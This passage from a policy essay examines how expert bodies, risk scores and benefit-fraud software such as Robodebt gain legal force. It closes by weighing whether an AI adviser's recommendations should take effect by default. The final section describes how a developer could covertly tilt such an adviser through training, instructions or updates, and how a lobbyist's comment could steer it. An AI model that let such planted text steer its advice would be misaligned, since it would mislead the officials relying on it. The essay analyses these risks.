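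Under the 2009 deal, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, at first 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000. The United States cut its list of sanctions, then dropped the rest in 2011. WTO rules did not let the EU reserve the quota for the United States, and suppliers such as Australia and Uruguay took a growing share. In 2019 the EU agreed to set aside 35,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years. The compensation went only to American ranchers willing to give up hormones, because beef from treated cattle remained shut out.

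### Protectionism and the right to be cautious

The main argument for a science test is that any government can call a trade barrier a safety rule. Motives are hard to prove, and foreign exporters have no vote in the country that shuts them out. Requiring evidence exposes some of the barriers presented as safety rules. In 1998 the Appellate Body also ruled against Australia's ban on fresh salmon, which Australia had justified by the risk of fish diseases. Australia let in herring for bait and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk.

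Critics reply that how much risk to accept is a question of values. A society might refuse even one extra cancer per million people if the only benefit is slightly cheaper beef. The agreement partly protects this choice. The Appellate Body called a government's right to set its own level of protection important, and held that a risk need not reach any minimum size before a government may act on it. A government may aim for no added risk, provided it has evidence that there is a risk to avoid.

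The critics also object that majority scientific opinion would decide for everyone. The Appellate Body answered in 1998 that a risk assessment may include minority views. It said that responsible governments usually follow mainstream opinion but may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when lives are at stake. This gives governments considerable freedom, though the ruling's treatment of Lucier shows that the dissenting scientist must have studied the particular risk. A government with a research budget can commission such work, as the EU did, so the rule favours rich importers. It also encourages governments to look for scientists who already agree with them.

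Respect for minority scientific opinion does not help people whose objections are not scientific, such as Europeans who dislike hormones because they distrust industrial farming or think it unnatural to speed up an animal's growth. Labels would let these people avoid the meat while others bought it. The EU told the panel that it had considered relying on exporters' labels but that this would not achieve zero exposure to added hormones. That is true, but it is a weak reason to stop willing consumers from buying the meat when the evidence of harm is limited.

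The science test is useful mainly because it makes governments produce evidence that others can examine. It is less reliable at identifying protectionism. The hormone ban failed the test even though the Appellate Body thought it sincere, and a protectionist ban backed by a few respectable studies might pass.

### Enforcement without an appeal court

The United States complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, and for years it blocked new appointments. By December 2019 only one member remained, and each appeal needs three. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but the Appellate Body cannot hear the case, so the panel's ruling has no legal effect and the winner cannot get authority to retaliate. Panama did this in January 2025 after losing a case over its restrictions on food from Costa Rica.

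The EU, Canada and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. Canada could therefore still get a final ruling on the hormone ban, but in a case between the United States and the EU, either side could block one. Codex standards still influence countries that want to follow WTO law, but between the United States and the EU they have lost most of the force that sanctions gave them.

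American pressure on European rules now comes mostly through direct negotiation. In August 2025, as part of a wider trade deal, the EU promised better access for American pork and bison. It made no promise on beef and kept its hormone ban. In July 2026 Washington gave European officials a draft list of public commitments to roll back import rules, according to a Financial Times report relayed in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). The report mentions food and farm regulation among Washington's long-standing complaints. A senior European official did not expect to sign any new commitments.

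Hormones no longer seem to be among the main American complaints about EU trade rules. The American ambassador to the EU named deforestation, methane and digital rules among the main concerns, according to Mint's *The EU Is Cutting Tariffs on the U.S*, and in August 2026 the United States pressed the EU over its supply-chain laws. If the United States threatened tariffs over the hormone ban, as it did over British drug prices, it would not first have to convince a panel that the EU's evidence was inadequate.

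## Algorithmic recommendations that already carry force in government

Some governments have given the output of a formula or computer program the kind of force that others give expert advice. Kentucky told its judges to release defendants whom a points system rated lower-risk, but the judges often refused. Michigan and Australia relied on computer programs that wrongly identified hundreds of thousands of people as owing the government money, and those people had to prove otherwise.

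### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and often sets money bail, a sum they must post first. Defendants who cannot raise it stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the points system that Kentucky introduced in March 2011 to predict which defendants would miss court or commit another crime.

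Twelve questions produced a score from 0 to 24. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug abuse and the lack of a settled local address added 2 points each. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range. An earlier felony conviction added one more point, which made the defendant high-risk. Court officials phoned the judge and gave the risk level, but not the score.

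In June 2011 a new state law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, and recommended release without money bail for those at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that saying "flight risk" to an official over the phone was enough.

The recommendation combined the formula's prediction with the legislators' decision about how many people to release. They wanted fewer people in jail, so they recommended bail without money for scores below 14, which covered the nine in ten cases that scored low or moderate. Judges had been granting bail without money in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match that practice would have covered only scores below 4.

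Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million Kentucky cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The share released overall rose only from 63 to 67 per cent, presumably because many defendants who now avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it. Missed court dates and new offences also increased. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if judges had always followed the recommendation, releases of lower-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points.

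Comparing years can mislead, because the same law told police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, which changed the mix of defendants. Albright left those offences out and compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money. Before the law, when judges heard only the words "moderate" or "high", the gap was already 6.5 points. The recommendation therefore added about 6.2 points, or slightly less after allowing for judges who had not previously asked for the risk level. Because 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off got bail without money, the recommendation improved a borderline defendant's chances by 30 to 40 per cent.

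It did this without telling most judges anything new about the defendant. Even people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low-risk, became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed who took the blame. Kentucky's voters elect these judges, and a crime by a released defendant can end a judge's career, whereas nobody can tell which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble. After 2011, a judge could say that the legislature had recommended the release.

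That protection evidently had limits. Albright's data end in June 2013, but Stevenson followed judges for longer and saw them return to their old habits. The law also didn't assign anyone to check overrides. Federal judges kept closer to their sentencing guidelines when appeal courts reviewed departures strictly, but judges in Kentucky could usually override a recommendation with a couple of words on the phone.

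Research from 2019, described by The Intercept, found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white ones. Before the statewide law, lower-risk defendants of both races avoided money bail at about the same rate. The law created a gap of about 10 percentage points in favor of white defendants, mostly because judges who saw mainly white defendants changed their practice more than judges elsewhere.

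Virginia, which gives judges a risk score at sentencing, had similar trouble. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges there varied widely in how they used the score and disagreed about whether to use it at all. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient with young offenders even though the formula rated them as risky. This was not necessarily a mistake, because many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and the formula measured only the chance of reoffending.

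### Benefit debts in Michigan and Australia

A default is more dangerous when the citizen it works against has to override it himself. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two differed, often to an online account they no longer checked. If a claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the agency could treat the silence as fraud. It then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

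The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the first two years. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and about 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The lower error rate may be because staff prevented some errors or because they handled clearer cases. Either way, they were a weak safeguard, since many false accusations still got through.

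Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants had sued, and by 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. Some of the accused had filed for bankruptcy by then. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages, and that October, nine years after MiDAS began, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme started in 2015 and expanded rapidly in 2016. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the system took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would show A$500 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits and would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

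Michigan's error rate has no Australian equivalent, because the Australian method was unlawful wherever the government relied on averages alone. The government had used it to claim at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. From 2017 a tribunal rejected the method in individual cases, but its rulings did not bind the government in other cases, and the government neither appealed nor changed the system. It had also counted the expected savings in its budget, which gave ministers a reason not to look closely. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. Refunds followed in 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

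Neither program had legal authority of its own, since the law still required the agencies to establish each debt. They had force because the debt stood if the person did nothing. A former claimant might need weeks and a lawyer to contest a debt, whereas a Kentucky judge could reject a recommendation in seconds.

### Software that shapes the official reasons

Software can also influence decisions that officials make themselves. The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first assess disability claims to use a program called eCAT. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) explains that eCAT takes examiners through the five legal steps for deciding whether someone is disabled, then generates the agency's official explanation from their answers. Judges who later review the case read that explanation. The legal standard is the same, but the software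 sets the order in which examiners consider the evidence and limits which options they see at each stage.

In one update, the agency changed the program so that examiners could no longer use rule 204.00 to direct a decision, but it did not amend the regulation that contains the rule. Talbert argues that some such changes should go through public notice and comment, because a court cannot ask why an examiner left out a line of reasoning that the software never offered. In the airbag case, by contrast, judges could see which alternative the agency had ignored.

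The argument is sound, but eCAT is weak evidence for it. The agency wanted to stop examiners from applying rule 204.00 by accident, so the change may well have made decisions more accurate, and Talbert does not show how many claims it affected. His stronger example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that detains migrants, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk program could give officers. David Hausman found that releases fell by half. Albright cautions that the agency changed the program's risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

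### When a score counts as a decision

American and European courts have assessed the influence of algorithmic scores in different ways. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after police linked him to a car used in a shooting. The judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him at high risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the facts that went into his score but not how the program weighed them, because the developer kept the formula secret.

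In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, which the trial judge had said he would have imposed even without the risk score. The court ruled that judges may consider a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain scores must warn judges of the scores' limits, including that the formula is secret and that there are concerns about how such programs classify minority offenders.

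Such assurances are hard to rely on, however sincere, because the Kentucky recommendation changed judges' decisions even when it gave them no new information. The ruling also gave Loomis, whose freedom was at stake, only a warning to the judge, while the drug company in *Eisai* won a working copy of NICE's model.

The European Court of Justice instead considered how people use a score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, tells lenders how likely an applicant is to repay. After a bank refused them a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so the court had to determine whether producing a score was itself a decision.

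In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, argued that only the lender made a decision. On that reading, the lender would have made a decision it could not explain, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to. Where the law allows such automated decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the court added that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used a person's data. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim.

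### Whether people correct the machine

The right to human intervention offers little protection if the human usually approves the machine's output. The EU's AI Act still relies heavily on human oversight. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, including many used in courts, welfare offices and credit scoring, to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

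The legal distinction between human and automated decisions had drawn criticism before the Act passed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2022), first circulated in 2021, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction that an agency might try to avoid by having an official sign everything. Others stressed the official's discretion or asked for meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. He argued that requiring it makes faulty systems look safe and lets agencies and suppliers blame the official when something goes wrong.

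Later experiments partly support him, but they show people ignoring good advice as well as accepting bad advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that another group of radiologists gave accurate AI predictions too little weight and on average did no better with them than without them.

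Public officials do not simply favour advice from machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one large American city, about nine in ten bail judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm than if they had followed it, though the rest did better. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone outperformed the AI.

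Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. This would probably have stopped Robodebt, because its legal basis could not have withstood public scrutiny. It would have done less in Kentucky, where elected legislators had approved the policy and the early results looked good. An agency would have to keep measuring how officials use an algorithm's advice for years after adopting the algorithm.

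A recommendation can have more or less force in practice than in law, so reading the law is no substitute for such measurement. Kentucky's law made release without money bail the default, yet judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases it covered. SCHUFA had no power to refuse anyone a loan, but lenders nearly always refused applicants with low scores. The European test covers a score like SCHUFA's but probably not one like Kentucky's, because judges rejected that recommendation about half the time, even though it changed thousands of bail decisions.

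## What the cases share and where they differ

The weakest of the ten arrangements below only requires the government to listen to experts, while the strongest gives experts a power that ministers ordinarily cannot interfere with. Britain's drugs council is an example of the wider group of arrangements in which the government must consult experts and explain itself. The clean air advisers of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are an example of arrangements in which courts review an agency's reasons.

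| Body | Force | Who appoints | Who sets the criteria | What an override takes | If nobody acts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's rate-setters | Binding | Mostly ministers | Treasury | An emergency order, which lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it | The interest rate stays the same | No government has overridden them |
| US base-closure commissions (1990 Act) | Default | President, with Senate consent | Pentagon; Congress for 2005 | In practice, two-thirds of both houses | The list the president approved takes effect | Congress blocked no list, but has allowed no round since 2005 |
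| Medicare board | Default | President, with Senate consent | Congress | Equal savings elsewhere, or three-fifths of the Senate | The health secretary makes the cuts | It never had members; Congress abolished it in 2018 |
| NICE | Binding on the NHS | Health secretary (board); NICE (committees) | NICE; ministers set the threshold from 2026 | Ministers cannot override a single recommendation | The NHS has no duty to fund the drug | Ministers raised the threshold |
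| US Preventive Services Task Force | Default | Health secretary | Congress in outline, the panel in detail | The secretary's decision | Existing grades still bind insurers | Meetings stopped in 2025; the secretary named new members in 2026 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Advisory, but a score can trigger a 60-vote rule | Leaders of both houses | Congress; the Senate budget chairman can choose the baseline | The chairman's choice, or 60 votes | The bill proceeds if no senator objects | The chairman changed the baseline in 2025 |
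| Britain's drugs council | Duty to consult | Home secretary | Parliament, loosely | A minister's decision, with Parliament's approval | The drug keeps its class | Ministers rejected advice on cannabis, khat and nitrous oxide |
| US agencies under *Chevron* | Deference from courts | Mostly the president, with Senate consent | Congress | A court finding that the statute is clear or the reading unreasonable | The agency's reading stands | The Supreme Court ended the rule in 2024 |
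| EPA's clean air advisers | Comply or explain | EPA's head | Congress | Reasons that a court accepts | The existing limit stays | Mixed results in court; two mass dismissals |
| Codex food standards | Default in trade disputes | Member governments | Member governments, by vote | A risk assessment, or accepting sanctions | A stricter national rule stands until another government challenges it | The EU kept its hormone ban |

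Kentucky's bail formula would fit the same columns, as a default that judges could easily override.

### Who sets the goal

Expert power might last longer where politicians set the goal and experts choose only the means, because voters then have less reason to resent the experts. The Bank of England fits this pattern.

Several other cases count against it. Congress wrote the Medicare board's target into law, down to the formula, and abolished the board before it had proposed anything. Congress also wrote the criteria for the 2005 base closures and has refused every request for another round since. By contrast, the Federal Reserve chose its own inflation target and has kept its independence so far, and NICE used its own threshold for two decades.

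A divided arrangement may also have the advantage that politicians who want a different policy can change the goal and leave the experts' power alone. When British ministers wanted the NHS to pay more for drugs, they raised the threshold, and NICE still judges each drug. Fifteen years earlier, when ministers did not control the threshold, they set up a separate fund to get round NICE's verdicts. Congress could also have loosened the Medicare target, but the board's opponents wanted no board at all.

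### Where the fight goes

When expert advice gains legal force, the political fight tends to move from the decision itself to whatever determines it, such as the panel's membership, the threshold or the baseline. The best evidence comes from bodies whose advice gained legal force while their work stayed much the same. Votes in Codex became closely fought once trade law gave its standards legal weight. The lawsuit over the Task Force's appointments became possible only because Congress had made insurers pay for what the panel recommended.

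But politicians also fight over who sits on bodies with very little force. Alan Johnson dismissed the chairman of a drugs council whose advice he was free to ignore. And some officials resisted advice with real force without changing who gave it. Kentucky's judges rejected the formula one defendant at a time, and Pete Hegseth openly used an exemption to avoid the endangered species rules, leaving the biologists in their posts.

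The Bank of England is the most instructive exception, since its committee has binding power and no government has openly tried to purge it. The reason Tucker (2018) offers in *Unelected Power* is that politicians gain less by choosing officials when the legislature has set a specific objective, or in his phrase, "personnel is NOT policy". The Fed's goals, by contrast, are unranked, so a president who picks its governors can hope to change how it weighs jobs against inflation. This is a better argument for letting politicians set the goal than any claim about how long institutions last.

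### Cheap and costly overrides

An easy override should make experts' power easier to accept, but it should also make their advice easier to ignore. The drugs council and the Kentucky formula fit that second expectation, but the Climate Change Committee does not. Ministers could reject its figures with little legal difficulty, yet they have accepted all seven. Britain's budget forecasters cannot block anything either, but their change of view on productivity strongly affected Rachel Reeves's budget.

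Overriding advice can be legally easy but politically damaging. Stephenson (2004), in *Court of Public Opinion*, models voters who know less than their government about whether a law is good. If a court's opposition gives them more reliable information than the government's support does, they will punish a government that defies the court, so judges gain a veto they could not enforce themselves. The same reasoning probably applies to forecasters and climate advisers. But it depends on voters trusting the adviser more than the minister, and many voters agreed with the minister about cannabis.

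The cases give less support to the claim about legitimacy. Congress authorized further rounds of base closures even though it could hardly override a list. The Medicare board fits the claim better, because critics objected to a default that the majority could not easily override. Of the bodies with default force, the Task Force is the easiest to override. The Supreme Court upheld the panel because the secretary controls it, but that control probably did not make the grades more trustworthy, since he can also use it to replace the members.

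### How the arrangements fail

| Failure | Who can bring it about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislative majority or a high court | Medicare board; *Chevron*; binding sentencing guidelines |
| Replacement of the experts | Whoever appoints or dismisses them | US vaccine committee; EPA's clean air advisers |
| Vacancy | Anyone who can block or delay appointments | Veterans' facilities commission; World Trade Organization's Appellate Body |
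| Evasion | The official whom the advice should constrain | Cancer Drugs Fund; the Senate's 2025 baseline; Kwasi Kwarteng's "growth plan" |
| Rubber-stamping | Anyone who approves without checking | Michigan's fraud staff; Hungary's second fiscal council |

Repeal is the most open of these, since somebody has to vote for it or sign a judgment. Replacement is harder for the public to notice because the body keeps its name and legal powers. Rubber-stamping is the hardest to detect because it looks like agreement, and either officials or advisers can do it. Officials in Michigan approved computer-generated accusations with little scrutiny, while Hungary's council could approve whatever its political allies proposed.

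The damage from a vacancy depends on the fallback when a body cannot act. Vacancies stopped the veterans' closures altogether, but on the vaccine committee they only froze the existing list, and in trade law they let the loser block a ruling. A law's drafters can choose the fallback in advance. The law creating the Medicare board, for example, let the health secretary act in its place.

That choice meant the Medicare cuts could go ahead even if seats were vacant, and opponents turned to repeal. A judge suspended most of the replacement vaccine advisers, and the committee then had no members. Members of Congress could not amend a base-closure list, so after 2005 they refused to authorize another one. When opponents are blocked from one way of avoiding the advice, they seem to turn to the next easiest, so it is risky to judge a safeguard only by the failure it prevents.

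### Three theories of what to delegate

Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) assumes that a politician needs results good enough for re-election and gains nothing by exceeding that mark, while a senior bureaucrat wants other professionals to think her able, so every improvement helps her. Results depend on ability, effort and luck, but outsiders see only the results. When ability varies widely between people, good results are strong evidence of ability, so the bureaucrat works harder. The politician works less, because her effort then makes less difference to whether she passes the mark.

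Suppose luck has a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 0.1, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.09 to the bureaucrat and 0.38 to the politician, in the model's units. If ability has a variance of 4, the extra effort is worth 0.80 to the bureaucrat and 0.18 to the politician. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that difficult technical tasks suit bureaucrats.

Dividing resources is different because a politician sharing a cake among three voters needs only two of them, so she splits it between those two and gives the third nothing. Voters who don't know whether they will be left out would prefer a bureaucrat to divide it, if someone could instruct the bureaucrat to do so fairly. Politicians will still keep control of dividing resources because it wins them elections.

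The Bank of England fits the theory, but it is not much of a test because Alesina and Tabellini use it as an example. Base closures are a harder test, because deciding which districts lose their bases is plainly redistribution, and Congress delegated it five times. It probably did so because the commissions were dividing up losses. Legislators can hardly build a coalition by handing out closures, as they can with money. The wish to avoid blame, a motive the model leaves out, then favours delegation.

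*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) examines whether officials should have to seek re-election. The public favours one of two options, and its choice is right with probability p. An official knows which option is right but shares the public's interests only with probability c. Over two decisions, a referendum on each gets 2p right on average, and an official with a guaranteed term gets 2c right. A politician who badly wants to stay in office takes the popular option in the first decision, whatever she knows, and follows her own preference in the second because she no longer faces an election, so she gets p + c right on average.

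Suppose the public's preferred option has a 0.6 chance of being right (p) and an official has a 0.8 chance of sharing the public's interests (c). Out of two decisions, the referendum gets an average of 1.2 right, the politician 1.4 and the unelected official 1.6. If the politician cares less about office, she follows her own preference on the first decision and voters can remove her if her choice looks suspect, which raises her average to about 1.63. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who don't face re-election suit technical questions on which the public knows little and results appear slowly. They would give these officials narrower discretion and leave the most important decisions to elected ones.

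Bail in Kentucky fits the model well, since voters there could blame elected judges for releasing a defendant but could hardly blame them for jailing one. The Cancer Drugs Fund fits badly, because elected officials in the model neglect minorities, while David Cameron's fund favoured a minority of patients at the expense of others. Another weakness is that unelected officials in the model are drawn at random. Presidents and ministers choose theirs, and much of the trouble since 2025 has been about those choices.

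Tucker adds conditions based on democratic values as well as incentives. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise cannot justify handing over a decision, because experts could publish their advice and let a politician decide. He would delegate to an independent body only if the public broadly agrees on the purpose, the government cannot otherwise make a believable promise, and the work involves no big choices about distribution or basic values. Officials should work to a clear objective, decide by vote, publish the principles they will follow, and know beforehand what happens in an emergency.

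The Medicare board had a target that could be monitored, and it addressed a real problem of broken promises. But it would have decided whose income to cut, under a law that one party wholly opposed, so it failed two of Tucker's conditions and he would expect its repeal. The Climate Change Committee is a less clear case. Tucker doubts that environmental policy has enough agreement behind it for full delegation, but the committee only advises, which is consistent with his argument. Britain's main parties seemed to agree when they passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, but they no longer do.

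Agreement on the purpose can evidently end, and so can the need for a promise. Larry Summers, who co-wrote the 1993 study of central banks, told Tucker in 2017 that their independence needed reconsideration because the main problem had become too little inflation. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the post-2008 stimulus, which savers disliked. High inflation then returned, which revived the older argument for independence.

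### The case against rule by experts

The strongest democratic objection grants that experts know more. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls it a fallacy to infer that people should be in charge because they are experts. A doctor may treat a patient mainly because the patient consents, but most citizens have never consented to the people who govern them. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, adds that governing means trading one good against another, and that evidence is necessary for such judgments but never sufficient. No trial can establish how much the NHS should pay for a year of healthy life. Experts with power are also as open to its temptations as anyone else. Dahl would keep experts as advisers rather than put them in charge.

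Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that these bodies are not democratic merely because the legislature created them and can abolish them. People who authorize a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they may change their minds later. In her view, citizens defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decisions to match what they would choose themselves on reflection, and blind deference is incompatible with self-government even when people choose it freely. If she is right, the legislature's power to abolish a panel does not justify letting it decide by values the public does not share.

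Lafont's test still leaves room for a good deal of delegation. She accepts that people who know nothing about a technical subject can defer to experts without losing control, provided they have some reason to think the experts would decide as they themselves would if informed. A public goal, published reasons and a visible record can give them that assurance. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that we need not choose between democracy and rule by the competent, because a well-functioning representative democracy already tends to put more competent people in charge. Politicians are also not a neutral alternative to experts, since a government that breaks its promise on inflation before an election serves its citizens badly too.

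*Authority and Expertise* states a condition that both sides could probably accept. An expert's authority must make up for the unreliability of the people who obey it without bringing back much the same problem in another form. An interest-rate committee with a public target has a good claim to meet this condition. A panel whose members a minister can replace until they agree with him does not, because obeying it brings back the political judgment it was meant to correct. The objection is strongest against letting experts choose goals, but the line between goals and means keeps moving. The Fed's choice of a 2 per cent inflation target, for example, is both a technical and a political decision. Dahl conceded that democracies cannot do without experts and called the tension a serious problem, but set it aside.

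### What ten chosen cases can show

Six of the ten arrangements are American, three are British and one is international. They are well known, often because something went wrong, so less publicized successes and failures are probably under-represented. Replacement and vacancy look common partly because one American administration has used both heavily since 2025. The number of examples of each failure is therefore not a good estimate of how often it happens.

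The cases do not include arrangements that no government adopted. Alan Blinder suggested in 1997 that an independent agency could take over parts of tax policy, and Alesina and Tabellini note that an Australian business group made a similar proposal two years later. Neither the United States nor Australia has set up such a body. If politicians delegate only the decisions they are willing to give up, the surviving bodies will look more stable than bodies with the same powers over taxes or pensions would be. They may also look more influential than they are, because a government will seldom need to override a body that does what the government was already willing to do.

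## Whether AI advice should have default force

Suppose a legislature asks an AI adviser (an AI system that recommends policy to public decision-makers) to review the country's limits on air pollution. The system publishes each change it recommends, with reasons, and the change becomes law after 60 days unless the legislature votes to reject it. The developer, a private company, trains and updates the system and runs it on its own computers. In a comply-or-explain version, each recommendation would go to the environment minister, who would have 60 days to adopt it or publish reasons for refusing.

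| | 60-day default | Comply or explain |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The recommendation becomes law | The old limit stays, and the minister has broken the law |
| Who answers for an accepted recommendation | Nobody in particular | The minister who adopted it |
| What a refusal takes | A majority vote | Published reasons |
| What a court can examine | Probably only the procedure | The minister's reasons |

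In the United States, the default would be harder to override than the table suggests. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot cancel an official decision by a vote that bypasses the president. It would have to pass a law to reject the advice, as it must with a base-closure list, and the president could veto that law.

### The case for a default

Leaders often ignore good advice, and advice from an AI system might be especially easy to ignore. Human advisers can embarrass a government by resigning in protest, as members of Britain's drugs council did, but an AI system can't.

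Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that automated systems should be compared with the officials who decide now. Those officials get tired, favour evidence that suits them and treat similar cases differently. The paper cites research suggesting that machine learning could cut jailing before trial by up to 42 per cent with no rise in crime, or help inspectors find up to 600 per cent more water polluters. These are strong results, but they concern predictions that later events can check. Setting an ozone limit also means deciding how much to spend to prevent a case of asthma, and no later event will show whether that decision was right.

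Another argument is that AI may create problems faster than legislatures can deal with them. A sixty-day period doesn't solve this well, because it is far too long for a cyberattack yet short enough to run out during a summer recess. A government that needs speed could let a minister act on the system's advice within hours, by an order that lapses, instead of becoming permanent, if the legislature doesn't approve it. The Treasury's emergency orders to the Bank of England already work this way.

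Defenders can also argue that a default makes refusals visible, because legislators who reject a recommendation must vote against it in public. But the public record would not show whether a recommendation became law because the legislature agreed with it or because nobody read it. A comply-or-explain rule makes refusals just as visible and also puts a minister's name on each acceptance.

A default would also need a limit on how many recommendations can be pending at once. A base-closure commission produced one list per round, after months of hearings. An AI system could produce 200 proposals in a week, and a legislature that met on 40 of the next 60 days would have to deal with five a day.

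### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the law that governs agencies. A legislature that creates an agency has to rely on a body that knows more than the legislature does and may come to pursue different aims. Caputo sees the same two problems with AI systems. American law addresses these problems in agencies by limiting an agency's task and checking how the agency carries it out, and Caputo proposes treating AI systems similarly.

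Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the major questions doctrine requires Congress to be explicit when it delegates the most important powers. Caputo would likewise confine an AI system to specific tasks. He suggests that some matters, such as the thresholds at which an AI risk becomes critical and the military use of autonomous AI, should stay with people or with AI systems under close human instruction. Where a government does delegate, he would require the system to consider and answer public comments, and to give its true reasons, not merely plausible ones composed afterwards.

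He applies this to a company that must decide when a new model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The 60-day law fails that test because no particular person has to accept the advice. The comply-or-explain version passes if the minister actually makes the decision.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the comparison with agencies is weakened by how quickly an AI system could redo its work. Agency staff write a rule more carefully because they face months of work if a court sends it back. That pressure would be weaker for an AI system, which could rewrite its reasons in minutes, as often as a court asked. A lobbyist could also submit a public comment designed to steer the AI system that reads it.

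### Who controls the adviser

A legislature that creates an agency can at least see who runs it, whereas control over an AI adviser is spread across several technical decisions, most of which the developer makes.

| Point of control | What it can change | Nearest parallel among expert bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and objectives | What the system tends to treat as good policy | Appointing the panel |
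| Standing instructions | How it weighs one aim against another | Setting NICE's threshold |
| Updates | Every later recommendation | Replacing the vaccine committee |
| Records of queries | Who learns early what the government is considering | None |
| Access to the service | Whether any advice arrives | Leaving a commission's seats empty |

The developer chooses the text the system learns from and the scoring method that rewards some answers over others during training. If the people or programs that score the answers prefer light regulation, the system will lean that way, even though nobody told it to. The system also receives standing instructions before every question, and one added sentence could tell it to give more weight to industry's costs. British ministers had to issue regulations to change NICE's threshold, but a developer could change these instructions in an afternoon.

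Updates are also hard for outsiders to judge. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the members of the vaccine committee, reporters and a judge could look up the new members' careers. A new version of a model has no track record when it is released, and it may have the same name as the old one. An update meant to make the model better at writing code could shift its advice on ozone without the developer noticing.

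The AI's developer can see what officials ask unless the contract and the technical design prevent it. If officials asked about a tax on data centres, the company would learn what the government was planning before the public did. The company could also suspend the service. It might never need to, because a government that had let its own analysts go would consider that risk in every negotiation with the company.

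### Advice about AI, and hidden loyalties

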